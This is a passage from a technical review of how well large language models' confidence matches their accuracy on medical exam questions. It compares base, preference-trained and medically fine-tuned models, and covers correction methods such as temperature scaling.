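Testoni and Calixto also tested conformal prediction, which gives a set of options meant to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, here 90%. They sampled 20 answers to each question and used separate questions with known answers to set how often an option had to appear to be included. For Llama 3.1-70B, the cut-off was 35% of the answers. Its sets held 1.08 options on average but contained the right one only 85.5% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-70B reached 93.8% with 1.18 options, and OpenBioLLM-70B reached 90.1% with 1.40. OpenBioLLM's results in single specialties ranged from 86% to 92%, which is within the range expected by chance with 145 questions per specialty.

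### Possible causes

Difficulty is the simplest explanation for differences between specialties, because an overconfident model that states similar confidence in every specialty has a higher ECE in the harder ones. On the gastroenterology questions, for example, Naderi and colleagues found that stated confidence stayed high regardless of difficulty. Boie and colleagues did not measure question difficulty, so lower accuracy alone could explain the poor result in social and preventive medicine. Comparing specialties on equally difficult questions would show whether other factors contribute.

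Some fields may also have more ambiguous answer keys. When a key is wrong, a confident correct answer is scored as a confident error. Suppose a model states 95% confidence and is right 95% of the time, but 10% of the keys are wrong. Its measured accuracy falls to about 86%, and its ECE rises from 0 to about 0.09. Wrong keys also lower AUROC, so they could contribute to the weaker discrimination on harder question types.

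Many of the answer keys for the speech-language pathology questions may be wrong. All ten open models scored between 27% and 35% on these questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4.1 scored 31%, compared with 89% to 94% in the other four neglected fields. Larger models usually do better on hard questions, but here size made almost no difference, as one would expect if many of the keys were wrong. Physicians or therapists could test this by checking the questions that every model missed.

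The third proposed cause is the amount of training text. Boie and colleagues think dermatology and pathology may be overrepresented in the training data. *Large language models in healthcare*, a scoping review, also reports that overconfidence was greatest in specialties with few resources. But most of the models Testoni and Calixto tested were more accurate in four of the five neglected fields than in the common specialties. Llama 3.1-70B, for instance, scored 87% to 93% in those four and 75% to 85% in the common ones. The questions in those four fields may have been easier, since they came from different sources. Neither team measured how much text about each field the models had seen, so the effect of training text is still unknown.

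## Base models compared with preference-trained models

A model's calibration may also depend on how its developer trained it, whatever the specialty. According to a common account, base models are well calibrated and preference training makes them less so. There are good theoretical reasons to expect this decline, but most measurements use general questions, and those on medical questions cover only a few open models.

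### Why predicting text favours calibration

A base model learns by assigning probabilities to the next token. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the training text contains many two-option exam questions that the model can't tell apart, and the answer is B in a share *a* of them. If the model gives B a probability of *q* each time, its average penalty is

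$$L(q) = -a \ln q - (1-a)\ln(1-q)$$

The average penalty is lowest when the model's probability *q* equals the actual frequency *a*. If B is the answer 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.61 when the model gives B a probability of 70% and 1.39 when it gives B 99%. Training therefore pushes the model's probability towards the actual frequency, as calibration requires. Like the Brier score, this penalty is a proper scoring rule.

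A well-trained base model's probabilities reflect how often an answer appears in text, not how often it is true. If many documents repeat an outdated dose, the model will give that dose a high probability. We can expect this only for text that resembles the training data, so researchers still have to measure calibration on a new exam or question format.

### How a reward changes the probabilities

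Preference training, unlike pretraining, adjusts a model towards answers that people prefer. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method, developers first train a second model, the reward model, on people's choices between answers. The main model then writes whole answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the main model's probability towards answers that score well.

Imagine a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that answers B with probability *q* earns an average reward of

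$$R(q) = a\,q + (1-a)(1-q)$$

When *a* is 70%, the average reward is 0.58 if the model answers B 70% of the time and 0.70 if it always answers B. Whenever *a* is above one half, the best policy is to give B all the probability. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) gives the same explanation, that the objective favours putting probability on the preferred answer rather than matching how often each answer is right.

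In practice, developers limit how far the model can move from its starting point. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the relation between reward and probability for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Rearranged for two possible answers, it reads

$$\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(C)} = \frac{\pi_0(B)}{\pi_0(C)}\; e^{(r_B - r_C)/\beta}$$

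where $\pi_0$ is the probability before preference training, $\pi$ the probability after it, *r* the reward and $\beta$ a setting that controls how far the model can move. Suppose B starts at 70% and C at 30%, the rewards differ by 0.4, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The odds in favour of B rise from 2.3 to 127, and its probability rises to 99%. Since the developer chooses $\beta$, that 99% need not be close to the chance that B is right.

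The ranking of answers can stay the same after this change if the reward difference is larger on questions where the model was already more confident. This would explain how the tuned models that Bentegeac and colleagues tested could be overconfident and still rank their answers well.

### Rewards for sounding sure

Stated confidence could also rise because reward models give higher rewards to confident wording. Leng and colleagues tested this with RewardBench, a set of response pairs in which one response is better. They added a confidence score to each response, drawn at random from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low confidence.

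The confidence scores were random, so they contained no information about the quality of the responses. When two copies of the same response differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with high confidence, even if the response was the worse one of its original pair. When the better response had a low score and the worse one a high score, the models chose the worse response much more often than they did without scores.

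*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that OpenAssistant's reward model scored plain statements highest (4.03), emphatic ones lower (0.82) and hedged ones lowest (−1.86). Training with this reward model might therefore discourage a model from expressing doubt without encouraging it to stress its certainty.

Leng and colleagues then measured how PPO changes stated confidence. They started from versions of Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B that were instruction-tuned but not preference-trained, so their comparison isolates the preference stage. The table shows Llama3-8B's results on four professional subjects from MMLU, when the model answered without reasoning first. The four include medicine, but the paper doesn't report it separately. The last column is accuracy plus ECE, which equals the average confidence if the model was overconfident in every confidence band.

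| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning only | 48.0% | 0.431 | 0.518 | 91% |
| Ordinary PPO | 50.5% | 0.408 | 0.494 | 91% |
| PPO with requests for confidence | 50.1% | 0.495 | 0.498 | 100% |
| PPO-M | 50.2% | 0.385 | 0.493 | 89% |
| PPO-C | 48.0% | 0.332 | 0.526 | 81% |

Leng and colleagues' results for Llama3-8B don't support their claim that PPO made calibration worse. Across six question sets and two prompts, ordinary PPO lowered the model's ECE in nine of 12 comparisons, often because accuracy rose. When Mistral-7B answered directly, its ECE rose on five of the six sets, by at most 0.017. Llama3-8B was already badly overconfident on the professional subjects before preference training.

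The third row is better evidence for the proposed mechanism. The prompts in ordinary PPO training did not include a request for a confidence score, so the reward model had no such scores to reward. When a quarter of the single-turn training prompts included this request, Llama3-8B's stated confidence rose to nearly 100% on these subjects. The effect was much smaller for Mistral-7B.

The last two rows show the researchers' remedies. PPO-M retrains the reward model to favour high confidence on better responses and low confidence on worse ones. PPO-C instead changes the reward after the response has received its score:

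$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the response without its confidence score, $\Delta$ is a running average of such rewards, *s* is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, and *w* is 2. Stating 100% confidence adds a point to the reward if the response scores one point above the average, and subtracts a point if it scores one point below.

Both methods lowered ECE, but AUROC on the professional subjects stayed close to chance, so the model mostly stated lower confidence without getting better at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones. A version of PPO-M for DPO improved Mistral-7B more. When the model reasoned before answering, ECE on these subjects fell from 0.495 to 0.292 and AUROC rose from 0.531 to 0.614.

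### Early comparisons of token probabilities

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) is a major source of the view that base models are well calibrated. The Anthropic study tested base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on MMLU and several other datasets. When the prompt labeled the answer options with letters, the largest models' token probabilities closely matched their accuracy. Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt.

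Question format affected calibration even in base models. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced one option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both fell, and the 52-billion-parameter model chose the new option too rarely.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested models after RLHF, in what they call a quick experiment. The calibration looked very poor, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected it on three tests. At that temperature, an answer letter with a probability of 99% falls to about 76% if the other three letters share the rest equally, and one with 90% falls to about 55%. They show the effect as curves and give no ECE values. They also warn that more intensive training might distort the probabilities in ways that adjusting the temperature cannot correct.

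OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 used a subset of MMLU, which is not a medical test, to compare the model's calibration before and after post-training. Later papers, including one by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, cite the report as evidence that RLHF damages calibration.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* reports the accuracy of the GPT-4 base model but measures calibration only for the released versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, so it cannot be used to compare calibration between base and preference-trained models on medical questions. The table shows some of the accuracies measured without solved examples in the prompt.

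| Questions | GPT-4 base | GPT-4 as released |
|---|---|---|
| USMLE self-assessment, Step 2 | 90.6% | 84.8% |
| MedQA, four options | 84.5% | 78.9% |
| MedMCQA | 73.4% | 69.5% |
| MMLU professional medicine | 93.8% | 93.0% |

GPT-4's accuracy on MedQA fell after tuning. If the model had been overconfident both before and after, with the same average confidence, that fall alone would have raised its ECE by 0.056. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both tuned, but GPT-3.5 was far more overconfident at high probabilities, so preference training alone does not determine how overconfident a model is.

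*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports another accuracy advantage for base models, on a set of medical calculation problems called MedCalc. Base models did better than their instruction-tuned versions in most categories when each model had 20 attempts at a problem and needed only one right answer. This measure does not assess calibration. It favours models whose answers vary, so the result is consistent with the idea that tuning concentrates probability on fewer answers.

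### Stated confidence after preference training

If preference training distorts token probabilities, a tuned model's stated confidence might be more accurate than those probabilities. Tian and colleagues tested this on five tuned models in 2023, using trivia questions, science exam questions (SciQ) and questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). Many services did not return the models' probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from the agreement among ten answers and compared these estimates with stated confidence.

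The table shows ECE on SciQ, the closest of the three sets to a medical exam. For the last column, the model listed four guesses with a probability for each, and the researchers used the most probable guess.

| Model | Sample agreement | Stated confidence, one guess | Stated confidence, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.151 |
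| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.048 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.105 |

Across all three question sets, stated confidence with one guess had a lower ECE than sample agreement in 12 of 15 comparisons. On SciQ, though, most of the improvement came from asking for four guesses, which lets a model divide its confidence among alternatives. Omar and colleagues' format also allowed this.

Better calibration did not always mean better ranking of answers by confidence. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by how accuracy changes as a user keeps more answers, starting with the most confident. By this measure, stated confidence with one guess beat sample agreement in only eight of 15 comparisons. This makes their results easier to reconcile with the finding by Bentegeac and colleagues that stated confidence ranked answers worse than token probability.

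The five-model comparison includes no base models, so it can't show whether preference training changed stated confidence. Tian and colleagues compared Llama-2-70B's token probabilities before and after RLHF and found that the probabilities were generally less well calibrated afterward.

### Medical questions at each stage of training

These calibration comparisons of base and tuned models include medical questions only as part of general collections such as MMLU, if at all. The evidence that preference training harms calibration on medical exams therefore comes mostly from non-medical data.

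*Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides direct medical evidence from token probabilities on MedMCQA, measured by asking models for the answer letter alone. The table combines the paper's results for two small Meta models that other groups had tuned in different ways. The last column gives the Brier score after a correction developed in the paper.

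| Model | Training after the base stage | ECE | Brier score | Brier score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | none | 0.095 | – | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Self-Instruct | 0.170 | 0.242 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3-8B | iterative DPO | 0.233 | 0.272 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | instruction tuning | 0.149 | 0.237 | 0.213 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | instruction tuning, DPO | 0.251 | 0.282 | 0.212 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | instruction tuning, DPO, RLVR | 0.252 | 0.282 | 0.212 |

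The three Llama-3.1-8B models are successive stages of Tulu 3, a training programme at the research institute Ai2, so the models in the fourth and fifth rows differ only in preference training (DPO). ECE rose by 0.10 between them, while the standard deviation over five random splits of the questions was only about 0.01. The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards answers that a program can check, changed almost nothing. The rise in ECE is good evidence that DPO made one model more overconfident on medical questions, but it comes from only one training programme. The paper gives no MedMCQA result for the Llama-3.1-8B base model, so the effect of instruction tuning on that benchmark is unknown.

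Llama-3-8B has a base result, but the effects of its training stages are harder to separate. The Self-Instruct model, which was trained on instructions written by a language model, had an ECE 0.075 higher than the base model's, which suggests that instruction tuning can also harm calibration. The model with iterative DPO had a still higher ECE, but it came from a different group with its own training data, so preference training may not explain the whole difference. Another result, an ECE of 0.162 labelled as instruction tuning alone, is hard to interpret because the paper's list of tuned models contains no matching Llama-3-8B model.

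The corrected Brier scores are almost identical across the tuned models. Since the Brier score also depends on accuracy and discrimination, this suggests that preference training mainly raised the models' confidence and did little to reduce how well that confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

Luo and colleagues report ECE values on MedMCQA for two other base models, 0.070 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.044 for Gemma-3-12B. The paper's tables contain no MedMCQA results for the tuned versions, but on MMLU the tuned versions had average ECEs of 0.210 and 0.237 over 57 subjects. These values are higher than those of the base models, as expected, but the comparison does not separate the effect of tuning from the effect of using different questions.

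They also measured stated confidence in tuned models on MedMCQA, which might have tested Tian and colleagues' finding on medical questions, but the figures are hard to believe. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had an ECE of 0.656. An overconfident model can reach that value only if it answers at most 34% of the questions correctly, while Testoni and Calixto measured 78% accuracy for the closely related Llama 3.1-70B on their medical questions. Either the model stated very low confidence or something went wrong when the researchers extracted the numbers.

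### Temperature scaling

If preference training mostly raises confidence, temperature scaling, the simple correction that Guo and colleagues recommended, should undo much of the resulting miscalibration. Researchers choose the softmax temperature *T* that maximizes the average log probability of the correct answers to a set of labeled questions. An overconfident model needs a *T* above 1.

Temperature scaling does not change which letter is most probable, so accuracy stays the same. The ranking of questions by confidence usually changes little, but it can change when there are more than two options. Suppose a model gives its answer 69% on one question, with the other 31% on a single option, and 82% on another question, with the other 18% split evenly among three options. At a temperature of 2, these confidences become 60% and 55%, so the model is now more confident in its first answer.

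One temperature may not suit every question, because preference training can affect some tokens more than others. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces a method that learns to predict a separate temperature for each token. The paper reports 10% to 50% better calibration than earlier methods on three language benchmarks.

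### Using the base model to correct the tuned one

Temperature scaling needs questions with known answers, which take experts' time to produce in medicine. Luo and colleagues avoid this by using the base model as the reference. Their method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), gives both models the same unmarked questions and chooses the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's. It uses only questions on which both models choose the same letter. For each question, the quantity it minimises is

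$$\mathcal{L}(T) = \mathbf{1}\{\hat y_{\text{base}} = \hat y_{\text{tuned}}\}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i(T)}$$

where $p_i$ is the base model's probability for letter *i*, $q_i(T)$ is the tuned model's probability at temperature *T*, and the first factor is 1 if the models agree and 0 if they don't.

Questions on which the two models disagree would push the temperature too high, and enough of them would make the tuned model underconfident. Suppose the base model gives A 60% and B 15%, while the tuned model chooses B. With four options, the tuned model's probability for B can't fall below 25% at any temperature, so the closest match to the base model's 15% is an infinite temperature, which makes all four options equally likely.

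The table shows ECE on MedMCQA. For the first three models, Luo and colleagues used 30% of the questions to choose the temperature and tested it on the rest. For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, whose base versions they could not access, they used Gemma-3-12B as the reference.

| Model | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling with marked questions | DACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.218 | 0.041 | 0.039 |
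| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.198 | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat | 0.266 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| GPT-4o | 0.212 | – | 0.070 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.205 | – | 0.067 |

DACA did as well on average as ordinary temperature scaling, without needing an answer key. But a method that does well on average can still be poorly calibrated in one confidence band. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any band was 0.34 with DACA and 0.12 with temperature scaling fitted to questions with known answers.

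The larger remaining error for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 may come from using a weaker model as the reference. If Gemma assigns an answer 60% probability and a much more accurate model chooses the same answer, it is probably right more than 60% of the time. Matching Gemma's confidence would leave the stronger model underconfident. The result also depends on how well calibrated the reference is. Of the three base models tried with GPT-4o, Gemma-3-12B had the lowest ECE and gave the best correction, while Llama-3-8B had the highest ECE and gave the worst correction, with a corrected ECE of 0.080.

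Luo and colleagues also report that DACA raises accuracy among answers above a fixed confidence threshold, such as 90%. This helps someone who has already chosen that threshold, but accuracy rises mostly because fewer answers reach it. A hospital that could choose its own threshold would gain much less, since a single temperature barely changes which answers rank highest in confidence.

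## General models compared with medically fine-tuned models

In the previous comparisons, preference training mostly raised a model's confidence. The effect of medical fine-tuning is harder to predict, because training on papers, exam questions or patient dialogues may change a model in different ways. A hospital might choose a medical model believing that its confidence also matches its accuracy better than a general model's does. Few studies have tested this belief by comparing two models that differ only in their medical training.

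### What medical training can change

Medical fine-tuning most obviously changes a model's knowledge. If an overconfident model's confidence stays the same, its expected calibration error (ECE) falls when fine-tuning adds medical knowledge and rises when some is lost.

Whether fine-tuning adds medical knowledge seems to depend on the training material. In *M-QALM* (2024), models trained on free-text medical answers mostly learned the expected answer format and little new medicine. Models trained on multiple-choice questions improved on question sets they had not seen, and similar questions in the training data explained only about 60% of that improvement.

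Learning the answer format can change token probabilities even if knowledge stays the same. Suppose a model gives 60% of its probability to the four answer letters, including 45% to B, and the other 40% to openings such as "The". After training on exam questions, it gives nearly all its probability to the letters, and B rises to 75%. This rise improves calibration if the model was underconfident and worsens it if the model was overconfident. Renormalising over the letters removes the effect, because B's share among them was already 75% before training.

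Medical training can also change how a model expresses confidence. Textbooks and papers state many facts without hedging, so a model trained on them may express less doubt in words or give higher confidence percentages, even if the probability it assigns to its answer letter stays the same.

The fourth possible change is sharper token probabilities, which can result from repeated training on questions with one right option. For each question, the training penalty is $-\ln q$, where *q* is the probability of the right letter. If *L* is that letter's score before the softmax, then

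$$\frac{\partial(-\ln q)}{\partial L} = q - 1$$

This penalty is zero only when *q* is 1, so training keeps raising the right letter's score even if its probability is already 95%. On the first pass, the model has not yet been trained on the answers, and the penalty favours calibrated probabilities for the same reason as in pretraining. After several passes over the same questions, the model can memorise the answers, and the penalty is then lowest at 100%. The sharper probabilities may carry over to new questions. For example, average confidence on new questions might rise from 75% to 95% while accuracy rises only from 70% to 72%. Overconfidence would then grow from 5 to 23 points despite the higher accuracy.

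*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) argues that what a model already knows can cause poor calibration after fine-tuning. This may be because training on questions the model already answers correctly teaches it little and mainly makes it more confident. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama3-8B model on MedMCQA questions rewritten in an open-ended format. CogCalib, their method for reducing the problem, gave a lower ECE on other question sets than ordinary fine-tuning did, at similar accuracy.

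Further training on medical papers uses the same loss function as pretraining, so it should preserve calibration and might even undo some overconfidence from earlier tuning. Repeated training on short answers should make token probabilities too high, and training on assertive text should raise stated confidence. New knowledge should lower expected calibration error unless confidence rises by as much as accuracy.

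### MedGemma and Gemma on the Spanish residency exam

The most closely matched comparison on exam questions uses two Google models, Gemma-3-27B and its medical version, MedGemma-27B. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) gave both models 1,552 four-option questions from the MIR, Spain's entrance exam for specialty training. The models answered in Spanish with only the option number, and the researchers rescaled the probabilities of the four options to sum to one.

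Results for the 2025 exam are reported separately because candidates took it in January 2026, after both models were released, so its questions cannot have been in either model's training data.

| Exams | Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2024 | Gemma-3-27B | 75.6% | 98.8% | 0.234 | 0.792 |
| 2018–2024 | MedGemma-27B | 72.9% | 94.1% | 0.214 | 0.799 |
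| 2025 | Gemma-3-27B | 76.8% | 99.0% | 0.222 | 0.854 |
| 2025 | MedGemma-27B | 77.8% | 94.1% | 0.163 | 0.812 |

Across all eight exams, MedGemma's ECE was 0.026 lower (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.045), and its accuracy was 2.3 percentage points lower (P=.027). AUROC differed by only 0.002, so medical tuning did not help the model separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

MedGemma had a lower ECE than Gemma because its average confidence was 4.7 points lower. Its accuracy was also lower, which cancelled about half of the improvement in calibration. Temperature scaling can also lower Gemma's confidence, without changing its answers. On this exam, a hospital with some marked questions could therefore probably get better calibration from Gemma with no loss of accuracy.

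MedGemma's calibration advantage was larger on the 2025 exam, at 0.059, and the two models were about equally accurate. This is evidence against memorised questions being the reason for MedGemma's lower ECE. But the 2025 exam had only 194 scored questions and may have been easier than the others.

The MIR also shows why better calibration may have no practical benefit. A right answer earns three points and a wrong one loses one, so an answer with probability *p* of being right is worth

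$$3p - (1-p) = 4p - 1$$

points on average. A candidate should therefore answer whenever *p* is above 25%. Even among the tenth of answers with the lowest confidence, MedGemma was right 37% of the time and Gemma 39%. Neither model could gain by leaving questions blank, and MedGemma's lower accuracy cost it three net correct answers per 100 questions. (The net score is the number of right answers minus a third of the number of wrong ones.) In a clinic, a wrong answer can cost far more than a referral to a doctor, so the ability to rank answers matters more. On that measure the two models were equal.

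Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues also asked the models why they rejected each wrong option, and had Llama-3.3-70B compare the reasons with physicians' published explanations. MedGemma gave at least one unsound reason in 15% of its correct answers and Gemma in 13%, and neither was noticeably less confident in those answers. The true rates may be lower, because Llama-3.3-70B misread some reasons that involved double negatives.

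The comparison covers MedGemma's medical training as a whole, so it cannot show which part of the training lowered confidence. It also used a single Spanish prompt without reasoning, and the training's effect on accuracy might differ in English.

### The same pair on patient records and tissue images

Gemma, the general model, was also better calibrated than MedGemma in two other comparisons, though neither comparison used exam questions. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) used multiple-choice questions about patient records. Gemma had an ECE of 0.045 and a maximum calibration error (the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any confidence band) of 0.277. MedGemma was about as accurate, but its maximum calibration error was 0.707, and the researchers judged its calibration markedly poorer.

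Maximum calibration error does not account for how many answers a confidence band holds. The most accurate models in the study were right about 95% of the time, and models that accurate usually have few answers in the lower confidence bands. One wrong answer given with 71% confidence would produce an error of 0.71 if it were the only answer in its band. The figure is therefore weak evidence that MedGemma was worse calibrated on most questions.

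*Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) measured stated confidence on small images of colorectal tissue. MedGemma was right 40.6% of the time and Gemma 35.5%, but both usually stated a confidence between 70% and 95%. ECE was 0.553 for MedGemma and 0.535 for Gemma. If both were overconfident at every level, MedGemma must have stated higher confidence on average, since it had the higher ECE despite being more accurate. Gemma's confidence was modestly informative about which of its answers were right, while MedGemma's was uninformative.

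Temperature scaling appeared to reverse the ranking, with an ECE of 0.106 for MedGemma and 0.146 for Gemma. The fitted temperature was 200 for both, which turns almost any stated percentage into about 50%. Each model's corrected ECE is therefore roughly the difference between 50% and its accuracy, so MedGemma's lower value reflects its higher accuracy and doesn't measure the quality of its confidence.

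### BioMistral in seven languages

*BioMistral* (Labrak, Bazoge and colleagues, 2024) is an older matched comparison that tests how further training on medical papers affects a model. The researchers trained Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 on 3 billion tokens from about 1.47 million documents in PubMed Central, a free archive. They compared the resulting model, BioMistral 7B, with the original on ten question-answering tasks, including MedQA and MedMCQA. They also used GPT-3.5 Turbo to translate the questions into seven languages.

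The table gives the average ECE over the ten tasks, calculated from the probabilities of the answer options. The last column shows a model that combines the weights of the other two equally, using a method called SLERP.

| Language | Mistral 7B Instruct | BioMistral 7B | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.166 | 0.139 | 0.148 |
| Chinese | 0.181 | 0.197 | 0.168 |
| French | 0.168 | 0.135 | 0.145 |
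| German | 0.180 | 0.152 | 0.158 |
| Portuguese | 0.166 | 0.152 | 0.153 |
| Russian | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.161 |
| Spanish | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.154 |

BioMistral had a lower ECE than its parent model in every language except Chinese, and its average over the seven languages was 0.02 lower. Labrak and colleagues write that the extra training improved calibration in all languages, particularly English and French, but their table has no English results and they also note the worse result in Chinese. The two models had similar accuracy in all seven languages, so the improvement probably came mostly from lower confidence. This fits the prediction that training on papers can reduce existing overconfidence.

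An average over ten tasks can hide opposite changes in individual tasks. On the original English questions, BioMistral was slightly more accurate than its parent on MedQA (44.4% against 42.3%) and MedMCQA (43.9% against 42.8%), but much less accurate on PubMedQA (37.6% against 72.2%). The calibration results combine exam questions with the other tasks, and they include no measure of how well confidence distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

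Labrak and colleagues conclude that merging tends to harm calibration. The SLERP model is a partial exception. Its ECE was lower than Mistral's in all seven languages and lower than BioMistral's in Chinese. It was also the most accurate of the three models in English. Two other merging methods produced an average ECE close to Mistral's.

Older medical models looked much better calibrated in the same test. ECE was between 0.04 and 0.08 for MedAlpaca 7B and between 0.04 and 0.05 for BioMedGPT-LM-7B, both derived from Meta's Llama models. They were also less accurate, answering 35% and 39% of the English MedQA questions correctly. A model with low accuracy can still have a low ECE if it spreads its probability over the options. Labrak and colleagues suggest that the Llama base models may explain the difference, but they did not test those models, so these results don't show what medical training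 contributed.

### Medical jargon in health records

Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, found that Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical, a version trained on medical data, was more overconfident than Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested both models on terms from health records. In one task, the models had to choose the right definition of a term from five options. In the other, they had to decide whether a term was jargon that a layperson would probably not understand.

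| Task | Questions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | UltraMedical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a definition | 1,495 | 76.1% | 74.1% |
| Identifying jargon | 2,990 | 58.8% | 53.1% |

On both tasks, UltraMedical falls further below the diagonal of the reliability diagram than the general model does in the high-confidence bands. Its lower accuracy probably accounts for part of this, but on the second task the two models also scored the answer letters differently. On questions that only one of the models got wrong, Keng and Sun found that UltraMedical's wrong answer led the right one by 3.04 points on average, and the general model's by 1.64. With two options, a lead of 3.04 gives the wrong answer a probability of 95%, and a lead of 1.64 gives it 84%.

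Of the 368 questions that only UltraMedical missed, it wrongly called the term jargon on 367. Keng and Sun traced this tendency by splitting each answer's score into contributions from the model's internal components. The two models relied largely on the same components, but UltraMedical gave more weight to some that favoured the answer "jargon". When Keng and Sun adjusted the weights using separate training examples, UltraMedical's accuracy on the jargon task rose to 56.1%. The result suggests that fine-tuning can strengthen an existing tendency without adding knowledge, although the analysis covers only the components' direct effects on the answer.

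The labels in the jargon task weaken this evidence. Experts had marked all the terms, including those labelled "not jargon", as hard for people with no more than a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun relabelled a term as "not jargon" if its medical definition was close to an everyday dictionary definition. Many of UltraMedical's errors may therefore be defensible. For example, calling "tablet" or "addiction" jargon counts as an error, although the experts had marked both as hard.

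The definition task has clearer answers, so its reliability diagram is better evidence of overconfidence. But the medical content of the training may not have caused that overconfidence. Keng and Sun point out that UltraMedical's training data and procedure could both have affected the result. They tried to train their own version under controlled conditions, but it was not reliable enough to use.

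### Models that do not share a parent

The largest reported gap comes from questions about medical images. In *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 1,179 closed-ended questions from three collections. The table shows the averages for stated confidence with a plain prompt.

| Model | Type | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med | medical | 0.443 | 0.495 |
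| LLaVA-NeXT | general | 0.327 | 0.564 |
| Molmo | general | 0.277 | 0.519 |
| MedVLM-R1 | medical | 0.256 | 0.496 |

Du and colleagues compare LLaVA-Med with Molmo and suggest that supervised fine-tuning on medical data may harm calibration. But LLaVA-Med is not a fine-tuned version of Molmo, so the 0.17 gap in ECE also reflects different architectures and training data. LLaVA-NeXT is a closer comparison because both LLaVA models use a 7-billion-parameter Mistral language model, and the gap between them is 0.12. The paper does not report accuracy alongside ECE, so part of either gap could come from more wrong answers rather than higher confidence.

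MedVLM-R1, the other medical model, had the lowest ECE of the four. This result contradicts the broad claim that medical models are worse calibrated. It may not contradict a claim about supervised fine-tuning alone, because MedVLM-R1's developers trained it with reinforcement learning.

The four models' stated confidence was of little use for identifying errors. When Du and colleagues asked for several guesses with a probability for each, LLaVA-Med's AUROC was exactly 0.5 on all three question sets, as it would be if the model gave every answer the same confidence. They got better results by challenging the model's answer, then asking a general text model, Llama-3-8B, to rate the model's confidence from the exchange. This lowered LLaVA-Med's ECE to 0.262 and raised its AUROC to 0.551.

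Medical models looked better calibrated on short factual statements. In *Fact or Guesswork?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked models whether statements built from a large medical database were true, such as that a given drug is unsafe in a given disease. They compared calibration curves but did not calculate ECE. The general models' curves were erratic, while MeLLaMA-13B's stayed close to the diagonal from 50% to 100%. The curve for the other medical model, Meditron-7B, was far from the diagonal between 40% and 80%.

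The models differ in more than medical training. MeLLaMA has 13 billion parameters, while the general models whose curves Li and colleagues discuss have about 3 to 8 billion. The medical models also judged more statements correctly (82% and 83%) than the small general model families did on average (59% to 71%). Li and colleagues did not test either of the models that the medical models were developed from.

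The curves in Li and colleagues' paper are also easy to misread. As the paper defines them, the horizontal axis is the probability the model gives that a statement is true, and the vertical axis is the share of those statements that are true. Suppose a model gives a group of statements a 30% probability of being true, and 15% of them are. The point lies below the diagonal, which Li and colleagues call overconfidence. But the model would answer "false" with 70% confidence and be right 85% of the time, so it is underconfident in its answer.

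### How far the comparisons can be trusted

The table orders the comparisons by how well they isolate the effect of medical training on calibration for exam questions. "Near" means the two models come from successive versions of the same family.

| Medical and general model | Same parent | Questions | Signal | Calibration of the medical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B, Gemma-3-27B | yes | Spanish residency exam | token probability | better |
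| BioMistral 7B, Mistral 7B Instruct | yes | translated exam and research questions | token probability | better in six of seven languages |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, Llama 3.1-8B | near | MedQA, MedMCQA and others | semantic entropy | better |
| OpenBioLLM-70B, Llama 3.1-70B | near | MedQA, MedMCQA and others | semantic entropy | worse |
| UltraMedical, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | yes | jargon | token probability | worse |
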